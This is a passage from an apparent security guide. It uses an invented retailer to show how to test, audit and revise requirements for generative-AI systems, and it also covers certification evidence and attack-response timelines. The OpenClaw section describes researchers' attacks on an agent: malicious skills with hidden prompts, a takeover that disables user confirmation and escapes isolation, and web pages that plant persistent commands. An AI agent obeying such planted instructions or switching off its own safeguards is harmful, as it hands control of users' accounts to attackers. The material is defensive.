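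If an attack fails in all 300 trials, its success rate is probably below 1%, by the 3/*n* rule. But at a 1% success rate, someone who sends 100 tickets has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. The retailer would need almost 6,000 trials without a failure to be confident that the chance of any of the 100 tickets succeeding was below 5%. A few tests of the payment service give better protection for much less work.

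Repeating one attack also reveals little about other attacks. If each attempt on Claude Opus 4.5 had an independent 4.7% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts would be over 99%, but Anthropic's figures put it at 63%. Some attacks evidently kept failing while others worked easily, and an average hides the difference. Testers should therefore vary the attack as well as repeat it. Sending 20 different tickets 15 times each also makes 300 trials, and it shows which tickets are dangerous.

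Every trial should start in a fresh conversation, with the settings customers get. The team then records the model's version and the count, such as 4 successes in 300 trials, because "passed" would omit the number of trials.

Grzelak and colleagues suggest using a second model to judge the responses, but warn that an attack may pass through the first model's answer and mislead the second model too. For the refund assistant, ordinary code can do most of the judging by checking whether the model requested a refund. Google's paper also recommends a fixed filter on the model's inputs and outputs, which developers can test separately, with predictable results. Such a filter works well for checking structure, such as whether a reply contains only permitted formatting.

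### The auditors that six US companies agreed to hire

Outside auditing of the most advanced models may soon become more common. On 29 September 2026, leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and Elon Musk's AI business signed a voluntary accord with President Trump. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers:

1. internal controls that monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, including risks of cyber, biological and chemical attacks;
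2. an internal team that checks those controls;
3. an independent outside auditor or evaluator that assesses whether the controls work;
4. a board committee that receives reports from the other three.

The accord had no dates at first. In December the companies agreed to hire the auditor by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum internal standards for their controls by 31 January 2027, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. An auditor could therefore start a month before there is a standard to audit against. The White House's December statement describes the purpose as "to monitor model safety", which suggests continuing work, whereas a check that the controls work could be done just once. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the pledges remain voluntary and that the auditors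 have no deadline to finish.

The accord concerns companies that train and deploy frontier models, so it doesn't cover the retailer's assistant. If one of the six companies hosts the assistant's model, the retailer can ask to see what the auditor found, but it would still have to check its own refund limit.

### Self-reports compared with measurements

Research on whether people accurately report their own security practices mostly concerns ordinary computing. In a six-week field study published in 2017, researchers collected data on the behaviour of 122 people and surveyed them about it. The answers matched the data for only a few behaviours, mostly tasks that require a specific, regular action. The participants were everyday users, who rarely think about security, so developers with test results in front of them should report more accurately. But the study supports asking teams for dates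 and logs instead of general impressions.

DSIT's evaluation of Cyber Essentials surveyed 606 organisations that held or had previously held a certificate and 516 that never had. Both groups rated their understanding of security and their confidence similarly highly. Yet some certificate holders said in interviews that the process had revealed weaknesses they hadn't known about. DSIT concludes that the uncertified group was probably overconfident.

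The evaluation also found 53 organisations that had a certificate for ISO 27001, the main international standard for managing information security, but not one for Cyber Essentials. Of these, 42% said they met only some of the Cyber Essentials controls. The sample is small, the answers are again self-reported, and ISO 27001 doesn't require the same controls. But a buyer who takes one certificate as proof of basic security in general could often be wrong.

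*Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?* (2024), a review of research on security controls, compares questionnaires with network scans as ways to measure security. Questionnaires can cover the whole organisation but depend on what people report. Scans give better data but reach only the systems that face the internet. For example, a scan of the retailer's website would detect an outdated web server but would not show the payment service's refund limit.

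### Do certified companies suffer fewer incidents?

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre found that organisations with Cyber Essentials made 80% fewer claims in 2022 than others with the same insurance policy. The government's overview page, *Cyber Essentials scheme*, now gives 92%.

Both figures compare organisations that made different choices about certification, so selection could explain much of the gap. The Record, a security news site, reported that fewer than 1% of eligible organisations held a certificate in February 2024 (just over 31,000 of more than 5 million). Certificate holders were also more worried about attacks, rating their concern at 5.8 out of 10, compared with 3.7 for organisations that had never had a certificate. Most holders thought it highly likely that they would have put the controls in place anyway.

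An invented example shows how large this effect can be. Suppose 1% of careful companies and 5% of careless ones make a claim each year, whether or not they are certified. If 90% of certified companies are careful, 1.4% of them will make a claim. If only 20% of uncertified companies are careful, 4.2% will. Certified companies would be 67% less likely to make a claim, even though certification had no effect.

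Not every organisation certifies out of caution, though. In the survey, 35% of users gave government contracts as their main reason. Limiting a comparison to those organisations would remove some of the selection bias, although companies that win government contracts also differ from the rest in other ways.

DSIT also cites research that found the controls mitigated 99% of vulnerabilities that attackers can reach over the internet. *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?* describes a study of this kind that reached a similar figure. Researchers invented four companies and picked 200 real vulnerabilities at random, of which 137 could have affected the companies. The controls fully or partly mitigated 98.5% of those 137. But the researchers assumed that the companies installed updates promptly, and real attackers don't choose vulnerabilities at random. The result is a reason to expect some benefit,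 but it is weak evidence of how many attacks the scheme prevents.

The review brings together 18 studies, 11 from industry and seven from universities, that compare security measures with what happened to actual organisations. Reducing the number of ways into a network and installing updates quickly consistently performed best. In data from the insurance broker Marsh, organisations that hardened their systems, for example by removing unneeded functions, were 5.58 times less likely to make a claim.

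The results for multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login, are the most relevant to attestation. Multi-factor authentication reduced the risk of compromise by 99% for individual Microsoft accounts. But when Marsh tested 11 controls across whole organisations, it was linked to the smallest reduction in claims. One explanation is that companies leave some accounts without it. Marsh's clients may also face more capable attackers. The review concludes that how an organisation implements a control matters more than whether it can answer "yes" when asked if it has one. A reviewer should therefore ask what share of accounts a control covers.

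Selection effects appear in these studies too. After an attack, 69% of organisations with multi-factor authentication paid a ransom, compared with 81% of those without it. Multi-factor authentication does not restore locked files, so the organisations that had it were probably better prepared in general.

Bias can also make security look useless or even harmful, because companies that attackers target more often have more reason to buy protection, and companies with good monitoring notice more incidents. Woods and Böhme's *SoK* shows how simple statistics on security and harm can produce spurious results. According to the 2024 review, Woods and Böhme found that the evidence available to them couldn't establish which measures reduce harm. The review is more optimistic because it adds newer studies and insurers' data, but most of its sources are industry reports, some of them from companies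 that sell security or insurance.

### Evidence for GenAI standards

None of these studies examines a standard for GenAI systems, and it is unclear whether anyone has compared incidents at companies that do and don't follow one. There has been little time for such a comparison, since OWASP released the first stable version of its AISVS requirements only in mid-2026.

The older findings may carry over only in part. Wasi, Islam and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that ISO 27001 governs how a company manages security, while an AI model can behave in new ways after certification when it receives untested prompts. They have no incident data to support this. Their argument applies most clearly to soft rules. A refund limit in the payment service is ordinary software, so evidence about ordinary controls should apply better to it.

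The retailer has only 30 systems, too few to learn much from its own incidents about whether the standard reduces harm. If one system in ten had an incident each year, the retailer would expect three a year. A standard that halved the risk would lower that to an average of 1.5, a difference that could easily be luck.

The retailer could learn more from an experiment. It could choose 15 systems at random to adopt a new requirement first, then have testers attack all 30 without knowing which are which. If the testers broke into ten of the 15 systems without the requirement and three of the 15 with it, chance would be an unlikely explanation, and the random choice would rule out the selection that affects the insurance figures. The experiment would measure how easily testers can break in, not how much harm results. The retailer should also exclude any requirement that blocks a known way to steal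 its money, because half of its systems would go without that protection during the experiment.

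## Revising the standard when new attacks appear

The invented retailer based its requirements, the attestations it collected and its checks of them on the attacks that the standard's author knew about at the time. When somebody publishes a new attack, the signed forms don't show whether the company's systems would withstand it. The retailer therefore needs a routine for deciding whether to change the standard and how quickly its teams must comply with any change.

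### The revision cycle

The retailer's security team works through seven steps every month:

1. Collect reports. Somebody reads the latest changes to the public catalogues, notices from the model's host and other suppliers, messages from outside researchers, and the retailer's own alerts and incidents.
2. Decide whether the attack applies. The team compares it with the reference architectures and the inventory. An attack that relies on saved memory can't work on a system that has none.
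3. Test the attack on a copy of an affected system.
4. Choose a response.
5. Publish the decision, with the reason, a version number and a list of the systems it affects.
6. Set a deadline for each risk tier.
7. Collect new attestations, but only for the changed requirements and the affected systems.

The first step is easy to neglect, as Cline's handling of Khan's reports shows, so the retailer names one person who must answer messages to its security address. Among AI security priorities, the experts consulted by Gekker and colleagues ranked better sharing of incident information second for importance and incident-response playbooks third for cost-effectiveness.

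Testing takes time, but without it the team might dismiss an attack that works or give 30 development teams extra work because of one that doesn't. If the worst outcome is severe and a test would take more than a week, the team assumes the attack works and moves on to the fourth step.

### Five possible responses

The table lists the responses from the mildest to the most drastic. The examples are invented.

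| Response | Who decides | What teams must do | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | Security team | Nothing | An attack on training data, when the retailer trains no models |
| Detection update | Security team | Nothing, unless an alert appears | Add a new trick to the nightly checks |
| Annex change | Security team and the requirement's owner | Meet the new value and attest again | Lower the refund limit from $200 to $100 |
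| New requirement | The company's full approval process | Build or change a control, then attest | Restrict what an agent may save in its memory |
| Emergency order | Head of security, or the deputy on call | Switch off a feature within an hour | Stop all automatic refunds |

The team records every "no change" with its reason, because the answer may differ once a system gains a new feature.

An emergency order must specify who can give it and how quickly a team must comply. At the retailer, the payment service has a switch that sends every refund to an employee for approval, and staff practise using it twice a year. With the switch on, employees would have to approve all 120 of a day's refunds instead of the usual six. Because of this extra work, the order lapses after 14 days unless the operations director renews it, and meanwhile the team looks for a permanent control.

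### Four triage questions

Triage means sorting new attacks by urgency before spending much time on any of them. The retailer asks four questions:

- Which of our systems are exposed?
- What is the worst outcome?
- Would an existing control prevent that outcome?
- Has anyone used the attack for real?

If no system is exposed, the team can stop at the first question. If a control outside the model already prevents the worst outcome, the team needs to update detection at most. Otherwise it changes the annex or writes a new requirement, and how fast it does so depends on the evidence of real use. When criminals are already using a severe attack, the emergency order goes out before the requirement is written.

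ATLAS can help with the last question. Cunningham and Dotter describe a new filter on the ATLAS website that sorts techniques by maturity, from feasible to realized. The retailer uses the filter to speed up a response but never to justify delaying one.

### MITRE's OpenClaw investigation

OpenClaw is an open-source agent that can carry out tasks across a person's computer and accounts without constant supervision. Users can extend it with "skills", add-ons that they download from a public registry. MITRE's report of 9 February 2026, which Sundar introduced, covers four cases:

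- On 25 January, a researcher found hundreds of OpenClaw control pages open to the internet. He could read the credentials for connected applications in a configuration file, and by chatting with the agent he gained full control of the container it ran in.
- On 26 January, researchers showed that a skill with a hidden malicious prompt could run any code on the user's computer. Flaws in the registry helped to make the skill look trustworthy, and it reached more than 4,000 downloads within an hour.
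- On 1 February, a researcher reported that one click on a malicious link could take over the whole computer. The attack changed OpenClaw's settings so that it no longer asked the user for confirmation, then escaped from its isolated environment.
- On 3 February, HiddenLayer showed that a web page could make OpenClaw run a script, which planted instructions in the agent's future system prompts. The attacker could then send it new commands from a remote server.

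All four cases came from researchers, so the retailer needs other sources for evidence of criminal use. Conscia reports that 341 of the registry's skills, or 12%, were malicious, and that most of them delivered software that steals data from Macs. Later scans found more than 800 malicious skills. Trellix describes attackers who trick users into pasting a command that installs another data-stealing program, and who hide instructions for the agent in emails and documents. Both companies sell security services, but others can easily check the count of malicious skills.

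MITRE's report predates the retailer's standard, so the retailer tries out its triage as if the current standard had been in force that February. In this invented exercise, the inventory lists OpenClaw on two developers' laptops. It also lists three internal assistants, built on other software, that read web pages and save notes between sessions.

| Finding | Real use | Exposed | Existing control | Response |
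|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open control pages | Researcher only | Two laptops | Company rule against administration pages on the internet | Detection update: scan for OpenClaw's page |
| Malicious skills | Yes | Two laptops | None for add-ons | Emergency order, then a new requirement |
| One-click takeover | Researcher only | Two laptops | Company rule on installing updates | New requirement on agents' settings |
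| Instructions that persist | Researcher only | Two laptops and three assistants | Rule that keeps untrusted text away from tools, for the high tier only | New requirements on memory, and a new test in the annex |

The worst outcome is much the same in every row. An attacker takes over the agent, along with every account it can use.

The retailer's existing rules covered more of these cases than their novelty might suggest. Rules about administration pages and updates are older than generative AI. The requirement to replace credentials every 30 days would have limited how long a stolen key worked, and the separate rule on revoking credentials would have disabled the key within hours of somebody noticing the theft. But nobody had attested to anything for the two laptops because the developers had never declared OpenClaw as a system.

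Three subjects were missing: add-ons, changes to an agent's own settings, and memory. The author drafts four requirements:

- AGT-1: An agent may load only the add-ons that the annex lists, each at a fixed version.
- AGT-2: The agent's account must not be able to change the settings that enforce approval or isolation.
- AGT-3: Text from outside the company must not be able to change an agent's standing instructions.
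- AGT-4: The system must refuse to save a note that lacks a source or an expiry date.

A reviewer can test AGT-2 by logging in with the agent's account and trying to switch off approval. AGT-4 addresses a weakness that MITRE found in OpenClaw. OpenClaw stored text from web pages, users and skills in the same way, with no expiry and no record of how much to trust it.

The author couldn't have copied these from MITRE's report, which marks the mitigations for three techniques as "Still Under Investigation": malicious links, escape from the isolated environment, and changes to an agent's configuration. Configuration changes are also among the techniques that MITRE saw most often. *MITRE ATLAS OpenClaw Investigation Discovers New and Likeliest Techniques* (Sundar, 2026) explains that MITRE's team mapped the attacks to find chokepoints, where one control could block several routes. The team had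 identified configuration changes as a chokepoint but did not yet have a control to recommend for them.

Where MITRE lists mitigations, it often pairs "Generative AI Guardrails" with restrictions on the tools an agent may use after reading untrusted data. The retailer prioritizes the restrictions because adaptive attackers have beaten most published detectors.

The emergency order requires the two developers to remove OpenClaw, not just update it. Conscia reports that version 2026.1.29 fixed the one-click flaw, but an updated copy could still load a malicious skill. If the retailer had issued the order on 10 February and blocked the program on all its computers, the block would probably also have stopped the OpenClaw installation that came with the unauthorised Cline release a week later.

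The retailer's decision for the refund assistant is "no change" because the assistant loads no add-ons, reads no web pages and has no memory, and the payment service enforces its approvals. The retailer writes down these reasons because a developer might add memory next spring.

### How the public sources change

ATLAS releases have become much more frequent. Vectra AI dates version 5.1.0, with 84 techniques, to November 2025 and version 5.4.0 to February 2026, which suggests about one release a month. Cunningham and Dotter confirmed the monthly schedule in May. By August the catalogue had 101 techniques, so it had grown by roughly two a month, few enough for one person to read.

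MITRE has also begun to publish rapid-response reports between its regular releases. Its report on OpenClaw came out 15 days after the first of the four cases it covers and six days after the last. Suppliers may publish useful material too. For example, OpenClaw's community maintains a *Threat model (MITRE ATLAS)*, which it calls a living document and still labels a draft of version 1.0.

Each source has its own schedule and its own way of changing.

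| Source | Recent changes | What can break a reference | What to cite |
|---|---|---|---|
| ATLAS | Monthly releases | New names for techniques | The technique and the release |
| ATT&CK | Releases in April, August and October 2026 | Split, replaced or withdrawn entries | The entry and the version |
| OWASP's LLM list | New edition in August 2026 | New rank numbers | LLM03:2026 |
| AISVS | Version 1.0, with 1.01 in preparation | New identifiers | v1.0-C9.4.3 |

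OWASP's renumbering can cause errors in software as well as confuse people. Excessive agency was LLM06 in the 2025 list and, according to CyberSaint, is LLM03:2026 in the current one. Suppose the retailer had written "LLM06" beside its rule on tool permissions and "LLM03" beside its rule on suppliers, without a year. A program that compared these labels with the new list would match the permissions rule to unbounded consumption, the new LLM06, and the suppliers rule to excessive agency. The number of covered entries would stay the same, so nobody would have a reason to check the matches. If the retailer later deleted the permissions rule, the program would still report excessive agency as covered.

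Using names instead of numbers helps, but names also change. In 2025 MITRE renamed the ATLAS technique "LLM Plugin Compromise" to "AI Agent Tool Invocation". MITRE says it split ATT&CK's "Defense Evasion" tactic for company systems into "Stealth" and "Defense Impairment" in April 2026. A company with a control for the old tactic has to read the control to find out which of the new tactics it covers.

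OWASP's *Artificial Intelligence Security Verification Standard (AISVS)* handles revisions best. It keeps each release in its own folder and locks the folder afterwards, so the text behind v1.0-C9.4.3 should stay the same. A reference to "C9.4.3" alone points to the latest content, which may change. Major versions change chapters and sections, while minor versions can add, remove or substantially edit requirements. An update from 1.0 to 1.01 could therefore remove a requirement that the retailer relies on, even though it may look like a correction of typos.

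The retailer also borrows from ATT&CK's release notes. MITRE labels every change as major, minor or a patch, and publishes the list in human-readable and machine-readable forms. In the retailer's version, a major change requires teams to attest again, a minor one clarifies the wording without requiring new evidence, and a patch fixes a typo. The machine-readable form lets the company generate each team's questions automatically.

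ATT&CK also separates entries that another entry has replaced from entries that MITRE has withdrawn without replacement. The retailer does the same with its old requirements, keeps their texts and never reuses their numbers. In October 2026 ATT&CK brought back a technique for attacking phones that had last appeared nine major versions earlier.

### How long a new attack has to wait

Suppose the retailer revised its standard once a year, and each team attested once a year on its own date. If an attack appeared on a random day, the next revision would come between 0 and 12 months later, or six months on average. A particular team would then attest to the new requirement up to 12 months after the revision, again six on average. The total delay would average 12 months and could reach 24. If the two delays are independent, the chance that they add up to more than 18 months is 6² / (2 × 12²), or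 one in eight.

With monthly triage, it can take up to 30 days for a new attack to reach a meeting, and takes 15 on average. A 30-day deadline starting at the meeting brings the average to 45 days and the maximum to 60.

| Arrangement | Average wait | Longest wait |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly revision, yearly attestation on each team's own date | 12 months | 24 months |
| Yearly revision, attestation within a month | 7 months | 13 months |
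| Monthly triage, yearly attestation on each team's own date | 6.5 months | 13 months |
| Monthly triage, attestation within 30 days | 45 days | 60 days |

The middle rows show that a company has to speed up both its response to new attacks and its attestations. If the security team responds to every attack within a month but lets teams attest on their old dates, it still waits more than six months on average to learn whether those teams have the control.

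The figures rest on several assumptions:

- Attacks appear evenly through the year.
- The security team learns of each attack by its next meeting, and publishes the requirement the same day.
- Every team uses the whole 30 days, and none misses the deadline.
- The attestations are true.

Real delays will often be longer, because testing adds to the wait and a new core requirement may take months to pass the full approval process. If the core already covers the subject, the retailer can shorten the delay by issuing a temporary requirement through the annex. But a team may install the control long before it signs the attestation, so the wait for confirmation can be longer than the time the company is exposed.

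Even 45 days would have been far too slow for Cline, because someone used its still-valid token eight days after Khan published his findings. The retailer can therefore issue an emergency order at any time.

### Why response times matter more now

On 1 December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, which reports its hardest test of how well AI models can attack a company network. The simulated network had stronger security than the institute's earlier ones and no deliberately planted way in. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra broke into it without human help in all 12 runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

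Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* that the fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. GPT-6.2 Astra's median time was 15.4 hours and its median cost was $168, so an attacker with $5,000 could pay for about 30 attempts. The institute had spent five months building the network.

The test was easier than a real attack in some ways. The institute had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, and nobody was defending the network. The network was also smaller than most company networks and had no cloud systems or real users. Because of a configuration error, the models started with more internal access than the institute had intended, although they had no login credentials. The models attacked an ordinary network, so the results don't show how they would perform against a refund assistant.

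Still, a company can't assume attackers will need weeks to exploit a published weakness. NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* appeared the same day. According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*, the agency advises organisations to update internet-facing systems "within hours (rather than days)". The agency also expects models that anyone can download to reach similar abilities during 2027, since they trail the leading models by four to six months. An attacker could then run such a model on private computers, where no provider can enforce safeguards.

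Faster attackers don't necessarily call for more requirements. The NCSC has seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September, but it found that none of the exploited weaknesses were new (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). Earlier in November, the agency's head, Richard Horne, attributed the risk to vulnerabilities that organisations have "tolerated for far too long" and that attackers can now find at scale (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). If the NCSC is right, the retailer will usually gain more by shortening the deadline for repairing a known failure than by writing another rule.

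The argument applies especially to exceptions. The NCSC considers a risk analysis from 2025 or earlier likely to be out of date, and says risks an organisation once accepted may need reassessing. A manager who accepted a weakness in 2025 because it would take an expert a week to exploit may have to reconsider if a model can exploit it overnight for $168. The retailer therefore reopens every exception from before 2026, whatever its end date.

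### The cost of constant change

If each of the two techniques that ATLAS gains in a typical month led to one changed requirement, each team would face 24 changes a year. Suppose each round of changes takes a team two hours to read and organise, plus one hour for each changed requirement to test and attest to. Monthly rounds would take each team 12 × 2 + 24 × 1 = 48 hours a year, or 1,440 hours across the retailer's 30 teams. Quarterly rounds would take each team 32 hours, or 960 across all 30. But the average delay in responding to a new attack would rise from 45 days to 75, because the next round could be up to 90 days away.

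The retailer can apply changes monthly to its six high-tier systems and in quarterly batches to the other 24. That takes 6 × 48 + 24 × 32 = 1,056 hours, which keeps 80% of the saving without delaying changes to the systems that can do the most damage.

| Tier | New changes arrive | Deadline | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Monthly | 30 days | 45 days |
| Medium | Quarterly | 60 days | 105 days |
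| Low | Quarterly | 90 days | 135 days |

These hours are invented, and triage should bring the real number down because most attacks won't affect most systems. A team that gets new rules every month may also stop reading them carefully and start copying its old answers. Developers may put off a difficult change, hoping the next revision will drop it.

Haste can also cause mistakes, as when Cline deleted the wrong token. The retailer therefore has a second person check every emergency change the next day, using the test for the requirement the change was meant to satisfy.

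Retiring old requirements makes room for new ones. In 2023, Microsoft retired as many as it added. The retailer reviews its whole list once a year and retires a requirement if no system has the feature it concerns, if another requirement covers the same outcome, or if a shared service, such as a tool gateway, now enforces it for everyone. It doesn't retire a requirement just because every team has met it for two years, since the requirement may be the reason they do.

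### Measuring whether revision works

The retailer reports three measures to its managers every quarter. The figures are invented.

| Measure | How the retailer counts it | Latest figure |
|---|---|---|
| Time to decision | Days from the first public report of an attack to a recorded decision | Median 16, longest 41 |
| Systems on the current version | Share whose teams have attested to every requirement now in force for them | 27 of 30 |
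| Age of exceptions | Days since somebody first accepted the risk | Median 70, oldest 410 |

The first measure is counted from when the attack becomes public. If it were counted from when the retailer noticed, a security team that read nothing for three months could still report a decision time of one day. The longest time is often more informative than the median. The longest time here was 41 days, which means that one attack was not covered at a monthly meeting, and the team should find out why.

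The retailer reports the share of systems on the current version separately for each tier. Overall, 90% are current, but if the three late systems are all in the high tier, only half of that tier is up to date. The retailer counts systems with approved exceptions as late, because otherwise managers could reach 100% by approving enough exceptions.

An exception's age runs from its first acceptance and doesn't restart at renewal. An exception that a manager has renewed four times for 90 days each is more than a year old, and the weakness has been there that whole time.

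People can improve all three figures without making anything safer. The quickest way to lower the time to decision is to answer "no change" to every new attack. To catch this, a reviewer picks three "no change" decisions at random each quarter and runs the attacks they cover. If an attack succeeds, the retailer reopens that decision and checks the others from the same month.
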